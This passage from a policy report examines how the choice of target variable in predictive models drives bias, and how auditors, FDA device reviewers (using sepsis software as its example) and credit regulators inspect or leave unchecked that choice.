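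The fifth step sometimes requires new data. One organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had the relevant blood test. The organisation trained its model only on people with test results, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested people with high scores. Labelling untested people as healthy would have caused the model to miss those with the least access to care.

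Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, which Obermeyer co-wrote, proposes that regulators use the same test. Regulators would ask what information the algorithm should ideally provide, and whether it provides that information accurately, both overall and for protected groups. UnitedHealth's defence of Impact Pro would have failed this test because it addressed only how accurately the model predicted costs.

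A regulator could do this without seeing the model's code or features, which makes the proposal fairly practical and avoids most arguments about trade secrets. It would need each person's score and group, plus a measure of the ideal target. That measure is the hardest of these to get. Hospitals have health records for patients inside and outside a care-management programme, but employers have performance records only for the people they hired, so a regulator's test could miss a hiring model's effects on applicants who weren't hired.

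### When nobody can observe the ideal target

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Amanda Coston proposes a test for cases where no record captures the ideal target. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture something it shouldn't. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression. The auditor picks one or more acceptable proxies for the ideal target and an "impermissible" outcome, such as race, and tests whether the model predicts the proxies better than the impermissible outcome.

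The auditor first uses separate data to convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome. This step, called calibration, allows the auditor to test how well a score trained on one outcome predicts another. The auditor then calculates the error in each probability for each person, commonly as log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened, and ranks the outcomes for each person from best predicted to worst. If the impermissible outcome ranks near the bottom more often than chance would explain, the model passes. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may be faulty or the sample too small.

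Coston tested a model that used test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The test compared how well the model predicted acceptable outcomes (first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam) with how well it predicted gender and race. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to remove information about race also failed.

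The result for race needs care, because 93% of the students in the data were White. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its log loss for race would be −ln(0.93), or about 0.07, for each White student, and its log loss for grades would be −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, for every student. Race would therefore look easier to predict than first-year grades for 93% of students. Calibration doesn't remove this effect. The law school model's AUC gives better grounds for concern, because AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

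Another trial used COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The acceptable outcome was re-arrest within two years. The score did not pass when the impermissible outcome was being under 25, and narrowly missed passing when it was being Black (p = 0.0255, against a limit of 0.025). Coston stresses that a pass would not have made re-arrest a good proxy for crime, since police don't detect or pursue all offences equally.

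For the same reason, the test would probably have missed the fault in the care-management software. A model trained on costs should predict high costs much better than it predicts race, so the model would pass if the auditor accepted cost as a proxy for need. The auditor could instead list high cost as impermissible and chronic illness as acceptable, but would first have to realise that cost was a bad target.

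### Who gets to name the ideal target

All these methods depend on somebody's judgement about what the model should predict, and they give that judgement to different people.

| Method | Access it requires | Who names the ideal target |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing people with equal scores (Obermeyer and colleagues) | Scores, groups and a measure of the ideal target for the same people | The organisation |
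| The same comparison in a regulator's hands (Brookings) | The same records, from the firm or another source | The regulator |
| Simulating decisions under several targets (Black and colleagues; Elzayn and colleagues) | Features and true outcomes for a random sample | Nobody has to, because the simulation shows what each target would do |
| Testing discriminant validity (Coston) | Scores, acceptable outcomes and an impermissible one | Whoever sorts the outcomes into acceptable and impermissible |

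An organisation that defines the ideal target alone can name the one its model already predicts, such as future cost, and pass its own audit. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend a committee that includes people from outside the organisation, and describe a health plan whose committee brought together doctors, employers, policymakers and patients. A regulator could override a self-serving choice, but the Brookings proposal doesn't explain how the regulator should choose when a hospital, its insurers and its patients disagree.

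The tax researchers used simulation to show how many Black claimants the IRS would audit under each target, and how much money it would find, without having to decide which target was right. However, they needed data from random audits, which are expensive and intrusive. A lender could get similar data only by making some loans at random, including to people it expected to default.

The equal-score comparison takes much less work when the records already exist. The hospital in the care-management study had its patients' scores and medical records, so it could have made the comparison itself without asking the developer's permission.

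## Medical-device regulators: the quality of the labels and the choice of target

When FDA reviews software that diagnoses or predicts disease, it looks closely at who supplied the labels, how those people settled disagreements, and how uncertain the labels are. FDA's documents contain much less about whether a company chose the right thing to predict. FDA never reviews some software, including the care-management algorithm.

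### How the intended use sets the target

A device's intended use is the purpose for which its manufacturer offers it. The manufacturer also writes "indications for use", which name the condition, the patients and the setting. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a program made by Prenosis, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. According to FDA's authorisation letter (2024), it helps staff assess whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. It is for patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, which tests for microbes in the blood. The indications therefore specify the outcome, the time window and the population.

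FDA then asks whether the product is safe and effective for that use, so a reviewer can object when the evidence doesn't match the claim. If a company claimed that its software found the patients in greatest need of care, but had tested it against their medical bills, the reviewer could reply that bills are a poor measure of need. If the company claimed only that the software predicted bills, the same labels would match the claim. The hospital would then decide whether to use the prediction to allocate care.

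The first product of its type can influence the targets of later ones. New types of low- and moderate-risk device can go through a route called De Novo. For those it classes as moderate-risk, FDA writes "special controls", which bind every later device of that type. Most AI devices take another route, called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which requires the two to have the same intended use.

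### What FDA asks about the labels

The agency set out what it wants to know in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers. The reference standard should reflect the clinical task, and evidence from current medical practice should support it. When clinicians supply the labels, FDA recommends that the company report:

- the instructions the clinicians followed and the information they saw
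- how many took part, and their qualifications
- what the company concealed from them to keep their judgements independent
- how the company combined their answers
- how much they varied, and whether that much variation is normal for the task.

The company should also describe the uncertainty in the reference standard and explain how it handled unclear or missing results. The radiology managers who tested five imaging tools at a US hospital had to work out much of this themselves.

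FDA notes that a company may use a reference standard for training, testing or both. Device review could therefore be stronger than an ordinary accuracy test, because a model can be tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on. Suppose a company trains a model on medical costs but has to test it against doctors' assessments of how ill each patient is. The test can then show whether the model underrates a group that gets less care for the same illness. FDA also recommends reporting results for subgroups, which would give the company a reason to check for this. The test would miss the problem if the doctors' assessments also understated that group's illness.

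Other parts of the draft cover the target less directly. FDA recommends that companies describe the model's outputs, its thresholds and its loss function, which is the measure of error that training is designed to minimise. The description should be detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model, which would be impossible without knowing the target. But the information FDA recommends providing about data and model development doesn't include which other outcomes the company considered or why it rejected them.

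FDA's definition of AI bias covers "erroneous assumptions in the machine learning process", which is broad enough to include a bad target, but the examples that follow are about data. A model might learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner, perform badly for patients who are rare in the training set, or associate skin cancer with the rulers in photographs of it. A reviewer who relied on these examples would look for unrepresentative data and misleading features, and could easily miss a label that means different things for different groups.

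The recommendations aren't binding. FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a suggestion, and it issued this document as a draft on 7 January 2025. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finishing it on the "B-list", for documents that FDA publishes if resources permit. The document was still a draft when FDA published its fiscal 2027 list on 1 October 2026, but it had moved up to the top-priority list, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

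The same list includes new guidance on generative AI, where the reference standard is harder to define because a program that writes free text about a patient can't be scored against a single recorded outcome. FDA has asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists validation and the boundaries of intended use among the open questions.

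### A sepsis score and the doctors behind its labels

Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis. Under an older definition, Sepsis-2, a patient had sepsis if they had an infection and signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as a fever and a fast heart rate. Sepsis-3, from 2016, requires that the infection has caused an organ to start failing. Supporters of the change thought the old definition included too many people with ordinary infections. Critics worried that waiting for signs of organ failure would delay treatment. A model trained on one definition would flag some patients that a model trained on the other would not.

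Companies have handled the dispute differently. Cytovale tested its IntelliSep blood test, which FDA cleared in December 2022, against both definitions, according to Innolitics' *IntelliSep test*. Prenosis chose Sepsis-3 for its ImmunoScore. FDA's public decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, shows what the agency examined after Prenosis made that choice.

Prenosis trained the model on records from 2,366 patients at three hospitals. It identified sepsis both with software that applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to the records and with a team of three doctors who read them. The model takes up to 22 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results. Some of these are also part of the Sepsis-3 definition, which probably makes the target easier to predict.

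For the main test, Prenosis used 746 patients from three other hospitals. Three doctors read each patient's full record without seeing the ImmunoScore, and each decided:

1. whether the patient had an infection
2. whether an organ had started to fail, shown by a rise of at least two points on a standard scale called SOFA
3. whether the infection had caused the organ failure.

A doctor who couldn't tell whether the infection was the cause could answer "indeterminate", but then also had to choose yes or no. Prenosis scored the software against the majority's answers, then again using only the patients on whom all three doctors agreed.

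Judging by the published counts, the doctors split two to one on roughly a quarter of patients. Of the 698 patients in the main results, 151 had sepsis within 24 hours according to the majority. The doctors were unanimous on about 530 patients, 84 of them with sepsis, so they apparently disagreed on 67 of the 151 whom the majority considered septic. The software's AUC was 0.81 against the majority's labels and 0.84 against the unanimous ones, both above the company's goal of 0.75. The small difference could be due to chance, but clear cases are also easier to get right.

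FDA was concerned that the doctors worked at the hospitals that had treated the patients, since it recommends using adjudicators from other institutions. Prenosis therefore had panels from other hospitals review about 70 of the patients, using information extracted from their records. The new panels agreed with the original label for 68 of 70 patients. FDA accepted this and didn't require the company to relabel the rest. If the sample had the same mix of patients as the full study, only about 15 of them had sepsis, so the 97% agreement comes mostly from patients without sepsis.

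All this was about whether the doctors had applied Sepsis-3 reliably. Even if another panel reproduced every label, that would not show that Sepsis-3 was the right definition to use.

FDA did see some evidence that didn't depend on the definition. Prenosis reported what happened to patients in each of the software's four risk categories.

| Risk category | Patients | Sepsis within 24 hours | Moved to intensive care within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
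|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Medium | 157 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| High | 276 | 36.6% | 25.7% | 8.7% |
| Very high | 33 | 69.7% | 54.5% | 18.2% |

This is close to outcome cross-validation. Patients with higher scores did worse by every measure in the table, so the software was finding seriously ill people, whatever their diagnosis. Reviewers also used these outcomes to judge the software's mistakes. They were concerned about seven patients who had sepsis but received a low-risk score. None of the seven died, compared with 12.8% of all patients with sepsis, and FDA concluded that the patients the software underrated tended to be less severely ill.

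The comparison has limits. Doctors decide who goes to intensive care, so a group of patients they tend to overlook could look healthier than it is. Prenosis also tested one model against several outcomes, but didn't train a second model on Sepsis-2, or on deaths, to see which patients would have received different scores.

The 24-hour window also affects what the AUC means. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had developed it before the software produced a result, and the other 52 developed it afterwards. A hospital that wanted an early warning would care mostly about those 52. Prenosis reported results for the two groups separately, and in both, patients in higher risk categories were more likely to have sepsis.

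When FDA authorised the ImmunoScore, it set the special controls for all software of this type. Manufacturers must show that their method of establishing ground truth is "clinically justified", explain how adjudicators decided the labels for both training and testing, and describe the ground truth in the labelling (the information supplied with the product). Unlike the draft guidance, these controls are binding. They come close to requiring a firm to disclose and justify its target, although a company could meet them by arguing well for Sepsis-3 without mentioning any other definition.

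### The next sepsis device

Bayesian Health was the first company to use the ImmunoScore as its comparison, or at least the first whose clearance is easy to trace. The FDA cleared its Sepsis Flagging Device through the 510(k) route on 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026). The software monitors adult patients throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and flags those whose estimated risk is high.

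Bayesian Health tested it on 7,732 hospital visits. A computer program first screened out the visits with no sign of infection and related organ failure, using criteria chosen by infectious disease doctors. Doctors then reviewed the remaining visits, along with a sample of those screened out, and found 233 cases of sepsis. The public summary describes this procedure but not the definition of sepsis that the doctors applied. It mentions Sepsis-3 only when discussing the biomarkers that both products use. Hospitals may learn more from the labelling, because the special controls require it to include a description of the ground truth.

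The software caught 185 of the 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%. The company had aimed to show, with 95% confidence, that the figure was above 80%, but did not. FDA cleared the device anyway, based on its overall performance. Of the 1,895 flags, 221 were correct. A flag could count as correct even if it appeared after the sepsis had begun, as long as it was close enough in time.

FDA compared the products' purpose and performance and judged that their differences, including the much broader group of patients, raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness. But without a shared definition of sepsis, their accuracy figures might not measure the same thing. A hospital choosing between them would have to find out which patients each company's doctors had counted as septic.

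### The withdrawn question about clinical association

Until January 2026, FDA had guidance that asked more directly whether a software product's output was worth having. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, had developed the text, and FDA adopted it in 2017 as *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD): Clinical Evaluation*. It recommended three kinds of evidence:

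- **Valid clinical association:** is there a well-founded link between the software's output and the medical condition it addresses?
- **Analytical validation:** does the software process its input data correctly and reliably?
- **Clinical validation:** does the output achieve its intended purpose, for the intended patients, in real care?

A high AUC doesn't establish a valid clinical association. The ImmunoScore's maker would need reasons to think that patients who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria have the dangerous condition that doctors want to treat. It could cite published research or professional guidelines, or run a new study. This came closer than anything else FDA has published for medical software in general to requiring a firm to justify its target.

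It might still have missed the fault in the care-management algorithm. Sicker patients cost more on average, so a developer could have shown a well-founded link between cost and illness without examining Black and White patients separately. The developer also had to show only that its chosen output was good enough, not that an alternative such as chronic conditions would have been worse.

FDA withdrew the guidance on 7 January 2026 as part of a wider effort to encourage innovation in digital health, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The practical effect may be modest, because the guidance was never binding, manufacturers still have to show that a device is safe and effective, and the sepsis controls still require a clinical justification for the ground truth. But a company developing a type of software without such controls now has less reason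 to defend its choice of outcome before it starts measuring accuracy.

The idea survives outside FDA. The forum's document didn't depend on FDA's adoption, and the EU's 2020 guidance on medical-device software also calls for evidence of a valid clinical association, so the EU's notified bodies can ask about it.

In 2021, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. One is that reference datasets should be based on the best available methods, and another is that a model's design should reflect the device's intended use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted its own version in 2025. Like FDA's draft guidance, the principles focus on good labels and their fit with the intended use, and don't recommend comparing different targets.

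### Software that needs no device review

FDA can ask these questions only about products that are legally medical devices. Congress excluded several kinds of software from that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists them. One exclusion covers software for administrative support of health care facilities, including "population health management" and "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness".

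That wording fits the care-management algorithm closely. FDA's *Step 2*, an online guide for developers, says that software providing administrative support is probably not a device. The exclusion makes sense for billing and appointment systems, but it also covers software that affects who gets medical care. A company that predicts costs has a stronger claim to the exclusion than one that predicts illness, so choosing a questionable target can help a company avoid the reviewers who might have objected to it.

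The Act requires the government to report on the excluded software every two years. For the 2024 report, FDA reviewed published research, interviews, reports of harm and public comments, and found more benefits than risks to patients. Such a review could easily miss a bad target, because a patient who never hears about a care programme is unlikely to report an injury.

Another exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises health professionals. It applies to software that meets four conditions:

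1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The dispute over risk scores concerns the third condition. In 2022 guidance, FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease was more than a recommendation, so software that produced one was a device. When the agency authorised the ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were already using sepsis predictors that FDA hadn't reviewed. Epic's sepsis model was among the best known.

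FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions. The new one drops the statement about risk scores. FDA has not accepted that these scores meet the third condition, but it gives examples of scores for which it will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it won't enforce device requirements even though the software may be a device. FDA can later change this policy without new legislation from Congress.

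Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test doesn't need FDA review. It does need review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA hasn't said how long the prediction window has to be to avoid review.

A developer's choice of target can therefore determine whether anyone reviews that target. A company that changed its prediction window from one day to one year might no longer need FDA's permission, and FDA would then not ask what the company counts as a cardiovascular event. If the label were a hospital admission for a heart attack, the model could underestimate the risk for people who have trouble getting to hospital, much as a model that predicted costs underestimated Black patients' needs.

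The fourth condition requires that doctors be able to review the basis for the advice, which gives them some protection. In the new guidance, FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs and the algorithm, and accepts a summary of the general approach. A doctor might learn from this that the software uses blood pressure and smoking history, but not which recorded events the developer trained it to predict. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, still warn that risk scores without proper validation could endanger patients.

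### Disclosure through health-records software

A separate federal rule covered some of the predictive tools that FDA doesn't review. The US health department certifies electronic health-records software, and hospitals need certified products to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. From January 2025, a records company that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These included its intended use, the patients it was for, how the developer had tested it and what the developer had done to make it fair.

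The item closest to a target variable was a description of the tool's output value, but a developer could describe the output as "a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of complex health needs" without mentioning that the model had learned to predict spending. The rule also relied on hospitals to read the information and act on it. It didn't require the developer to defend the target or compare it with alternatives, and the health department didn't approve each tool.

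In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a large cut to its certification rules. If the rule is finalized as proposed, hospitals would have to ask for the information themselves or require it in their contracts.

The answers to the four review questions therefore depend heavily on a product's legal category.

| | AI devices in general | Sepsis software | Software outside device review |
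|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm disclose the target? | FDA's draft recommends enough detail to reveal it to reviewers | Yes, to FDA and in the labelling | Not to FDA; the health-records rule required a description of the output for some tools |
| Must the firm justify it? | The draft recommends a reference standard that reflects the clinical task | Yes, the ground truth needs a clinical justification | No |
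| Does anyone compare it with alternatives? | Not as a rule | Not as a rule, though FDA saw other outcomes for the ImmunoScore | No |
| Can the regulator order a change? | FDA can refuse to authorise the device | FDA can refuse to authorise the device | Not through device review |

FDA's sepsis decisions contain no example of the agency asking a company to predict something different. Review can also make it harder to change the target, because a company that significantly changes an authorised device may have to submit it again. A company that found a better outcome to predict would have to weigh the benefit against the cost and delay.

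### What outsiders can learn about the labels

FDA's public summary for the ImmunoScore is unusually informative because the device was the first of its type. Researchers have reviewed the summaries for much larger groups of devices, but they have mostly counted how many report accuracy figures, patient characteristics and fairness tests. Those counts give only indirect evidence of how often a summary identifies the reference standard.

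For *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues collected 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and analysed 519 of them in detail for evidence on six principles, such as fairness and robustness. None of the six was about whether the labels captured the right condition. The team found evidence on fairness in 130 of the 519 summaries (25%), usually a comparison of accuracy across groups of patients. The true share is probably lower, because the team had already excluded 586 summaries with no relevant evidence. The 130 are about 12% of all 1,105.

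Fairness reporting rose from 12.8% of the analysed summaries in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. But comparing accuracy across groups doesn't help when the label means something different for each group. Only 8.3% of the summaries included evidence on traceability, which includes where the data came from. Salih and colleagues point out that a company may have given the FDA evidence that was never made public.

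Device summaries often omit even basic accuracy figures. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024 had summaries with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and healthy patients that a device classifies correctly. Without these figures, a reader can't make comparisons like the one between majority and unanimous labels that the ImmunoScore's summary allows.

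Longer summaries wouldn't necessarily help. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) proposes the hypothesis, not yet tested, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess or challenge a device. The Bayesian Health summary fits this hypothesis fairly well because it explains the labelling procedure at length but leaves out the definition of sepsis.

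*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the transparency of public information about medical AI products. Products with peer-reviewed publications received between 22.7% and 60.9% of the possible score, while those without received at most 11.8%. The paper recommends that the law require specific disclosures, which could go into the EU's public database of medical devices. Requiring developers to state the recorded outcome, its definition and its time window would add little work, because they need all three to train the model.

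Trials that measure what happens to patients would provide a more demanding check. If doctors who use a sepsis predictor save more lives than doctors who don't, that is good evidence that its target was useful, whichever definition of sepsis the developer chose. A trial could also expose a bad target that nobody had thought to question. Such trials are very rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviews every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

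## Credit regulators: who defines a bad loan

The FDA let Prenosis choose a definition of sepsis, then checked how carefully doctors had applied it. EU bank supervisors write the definition themselves for one type of credit model. A bank that uses its own models to calculate its capital requirements must train them to predict default as EU law defines it. Models used to decide who gets a loan are regulated much less strictly. In the United States, each lender chooses what counts as a bad loan, and in 2026 a federal agency removed the rule most likely to make lenders justify that choice.

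### The default that capital rules prescribe

A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Riskier loans require more capital, and supervisors let some banks estimate the risk with their own models. The basic calculation for each loan is:

expected loss = chance of default in the next year × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed at the time

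Every term depends on what the bank counts as a default. Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation puts a borrower in default if either of these is true:

- the borrower is more than 90 days past due on a material debt
- the bank considers the borrower unlikely to pay in full unless it takes a step such as selling the collateral.

For consumer loans, the 90-day count normally starts only when the overdue amount exceeds both €100 and 1% of what the borrower owes the bank. Someone who is €120 behind on a €5,000 debt is over both limits, but on a €20,000 debt the same €120 is only 0.6%, so the count doesn't start. The "unlikely to pay" test leaves more room for judgement, but the regulation lists signs that a borrower meets it, such as bankruptcy or a restructuring that reduces the debt because the borrower is in financial trouble.

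The European Banking Authority (EBA) added detailed guidelines, effective in 2021, that keep a borrower who catches up on payments in default for at least three more months, or at least a year after a distressed restructuring. The EBA wanted a common standard because banks and national supervisors had been counting defaults differently, which made their risk estimates and capital requirements hard to compare. For example, if two banks each have 1,000 loans, and at each bank 30 become 90 days late and 20 of those reach 180 days, the bank that counts defaults from 90 days reports a default rate of 3% and the one that counts from 180 days reports 2%.

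Comparability is a good reason to have a single definition, but it doesn't show that 90 days is the best cut-off. US capital rules for the largest banks have historically used later cut-offs for consumer loans, at 180 days for credit cards and home mortgages and 120 days for most others. A credit card bill 100 days overdue could therefore count as a default at a European bank but not at an American one.

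The EU definition of default also exists to keep banks solvent, not to treat applicants fairly. It gives the same label to a borrower who defaulted after losing a job and one who never meant to pay. The definition influences lending because the regulation requires ratings from capital models to play an essential role in credit approval. But a bank can use those ratings alongside scores that predict other targets, and many lenders aren't banks.

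### How a lender picks "bad"

The people who build a lending model have to decide how late a payment must be for the loan to count as bad, and how long to track each loan. They might instead predict how much money each loan will lose or earn.

US banks differ in how they define good and bad accounts, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the FDIC's credit-card manual for examiners, describes the usual definitions for low-risk customers, in text that dates from March 2007. A good account has enough history and little or no late payment. A bad one is at least 90 days late, has a history of late payment, has been written off, or belongs to someone with a public record such as a bankruptcy. A bank can define bad differently for scoring than for accounting.

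A customer who was once 45 days late may count as neither good nor bad. Lenders often leave such customers out of the training data, which makes the remaining good and bad accounts easier to tell apart. If lenders also leave them out of the test data, the model will look more accurate than it is on real applicants.

FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously late on payments in the next 24 months. A shorter window would give developers more recent data but miss borrowers who get into trouble later. The dates also matter, because a lender that used only July 2007 to June 2009 would have learned mostly from the financial crisis. *New Definition of Higher-Risk Consumer Loans and Securities* (2015), a paper from FICO's rival VantageScore, averages default rates from that period and from July 2009 to June 2011.

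Some lenders also predict revenue. The FDIC describes scores that rank new card customers by the revenue they are expected to produce in their first 12 months, based partly on the balances they carry from month to month. Banks can use these scores together with risk scores when they screen applicants.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a card issuer has two applicants and records of 100 past customers like each of them. Ana does seasonal work. Customers like her often pay late in winter but usually catch up in spring. Ben has a steady salary and large debts, and customers like him tend to pay on time until they can't pay at all. An account that becomes 90 days late costs the issuer $3,000 on average.

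| | 100 customers like Ana | 100 customers like Ben |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 days late within 12 months | 20 | 8 |
| At least 90 days late within 24 months | 4 | 7 |
| Average interest and fees over 24 months | $300 | $700 |

The average profit on each kind of customer is:

Ana: $300 − (0.04 × $3,000) = $180

Ben: $700 − (0.07 × $3,000) = $490

A model that predicts 30-day lateness ranks Ben above Ana. One that predicts 90-day lateness ranks Ana first, and one that predicts profit ranks Ben first, even though he is nearly twice as likely to default. All three models could be perfectly accurate. If the issuer refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, Ana gets a card under the 90-day definition but not under the 30-day one. If seasonal workers come disproportionately from one ethnic group, the 30-day definition will disadvantage that group even if every label is correct.

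Refused applicants have no repayment records, so developers often guess whether to label them good or bad, a step called reject inference. The FDIC describes a typical minimum sample as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants, so more than a quarter of the labels would be guesses. These guesses depend on the lender's definition of bad, so a lender that changed the definition would have to guess again.

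### What Regulation B requires of a scoring system

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, prohibits US lenders from discriminating on grounds that now include race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" under the CFPB rules, a credit scoring system has to meet four conditions:

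1. It is based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

The comparison in the first condition requires someone to sort past applicants into creditworthy and non-creditworthy, and the rule doesn't specify how. The legitimate interests in the second condition include reducing bad debts and operating costs "in accordance with the creditor's business judgment". That wording would allow a lender to predict 30-day lateness, 90-day lateness or losses, and probably profit as well.

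Failing to meet the conditions also has narrower consequences than their wording suggests. According to an official comment, the conditions determine whether a lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor. A lender can still use a system that doesn't meet them, but the system counts as "judgmental" and has tighter limits on how it considers age.

The same comments suggest ways to revalidate a system, such as checking the share of late payers at each score level. The FDIC manual recommends a similar check to bank examiners. Such checks can show that the scores have stopped predicting late payment, but not that late payment was a poor choice of target.

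Regulation B also requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Those reasons describe features, such as a short time in the current job or high debt. Ana might learn that the issuer counted her late payments against her, but she wouldn't learn that it had trained its model to predict 30-day lateness.

### Bank supervisors and the purpose of a model

US bank supervisors see much more of a model than a loan applicant does. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issue guidance on model risk, which covers the ways a bank's own models can harm it. They replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026.

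Parts of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) apply to the choice of target. The guidance recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose, which helps developers choose data, methods and tests. Before using a model, a bank should normally check its "conceptual soundness", which includes assessing and documenting key modelling choices, assumptions and qualitative judgements. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. Such an expert could ask the card issuer why it chose 30 days and what would happen if it chose 90.

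The guidance would not oblige the issuer to have that discussion, though. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and refusing Ana costs the issuer only a small profit that will never appear in its accounts. Banks should also judge a model's results against the model's own objectives, so a model built to predict 30-day lateness would pass by predicting it well.

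The old guidance called comparison with alternative theories and approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling. The new guidance lists comparison of alternative assumptions and methods as one of several tests that a bank may choose to run. A bank could run that test by comparing targets, but it could also run it by comparing two algorithms that predict the same target.

The guidance isn't enforceable. Supervisors say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, so it doesn't address cases where a bank's data scientist lets an agent choose the target.

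At the same time, the OCC withdrew credit scoring guidance that had been in place for almost 30 years, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the withdrawn bulletin, the OCC (1997) also left the target to the lender, explaining that scoring models for applications "apply the bank's definition of good and bad accounts". But it told examiners to look for models that might have a disparate impact on a protected group, an instruction with no equivalent in the 2026 guidance. The three agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use AI.

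Even an attentive examiner has limited ways to test a model's target variable. Under the FDIC's manual, examiners check selected parts of the bank's own validation work instead of validating models themselves. For a purchased model, that work may include a report on software whose formulas the vendor won't disclose.

### How disparate impact reached the target, and its removal

Until 2026, disparate impact claims gave outsiders a better way to challenge a lender's choice of target variable than model-risk guidance did. Claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) proceeded much like job-discrimination claims under Title VII. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) apply Barocas and Selbst's argument to credit. They argue that whether a borrower defaults within a certain time is a subjective choice of target, so a lender that relies on business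 necessity has to defend it.

Kumar and colleagues found that nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on this theory. They attribute this partly to official interpretations that defined business need broadly, and partly to lenders' credible argument that scoring gives more credit to minority applicants than other methods do.

Courts also tended to compare only the qualified applicants from each group, which is sensible if everyone agrees on who is qualified. But if a court accepted the card issuer's view that people who pay 30 days late are unqualified, the comparison would leave out most customers like Ana, even though it was supposed to test whether the issuer had treated them fairly.

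In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability, the legal basis for these claims, as far as possible. Law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the administration also removed references to disparate impact from fair-lending supervision. The CFPB proposed a new rule in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final version on 22 April 2026. It took effect on 21 July.

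The rule deletes the "effects test" from Regulation B and adds a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. It also changes the official comment on credit scoring, which had warned lenders that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged for their effects. Under the new rule, a neutral factor is a problem only if the lender uses it to discriminate intentionally, for example by choosing it because it stands in for race.

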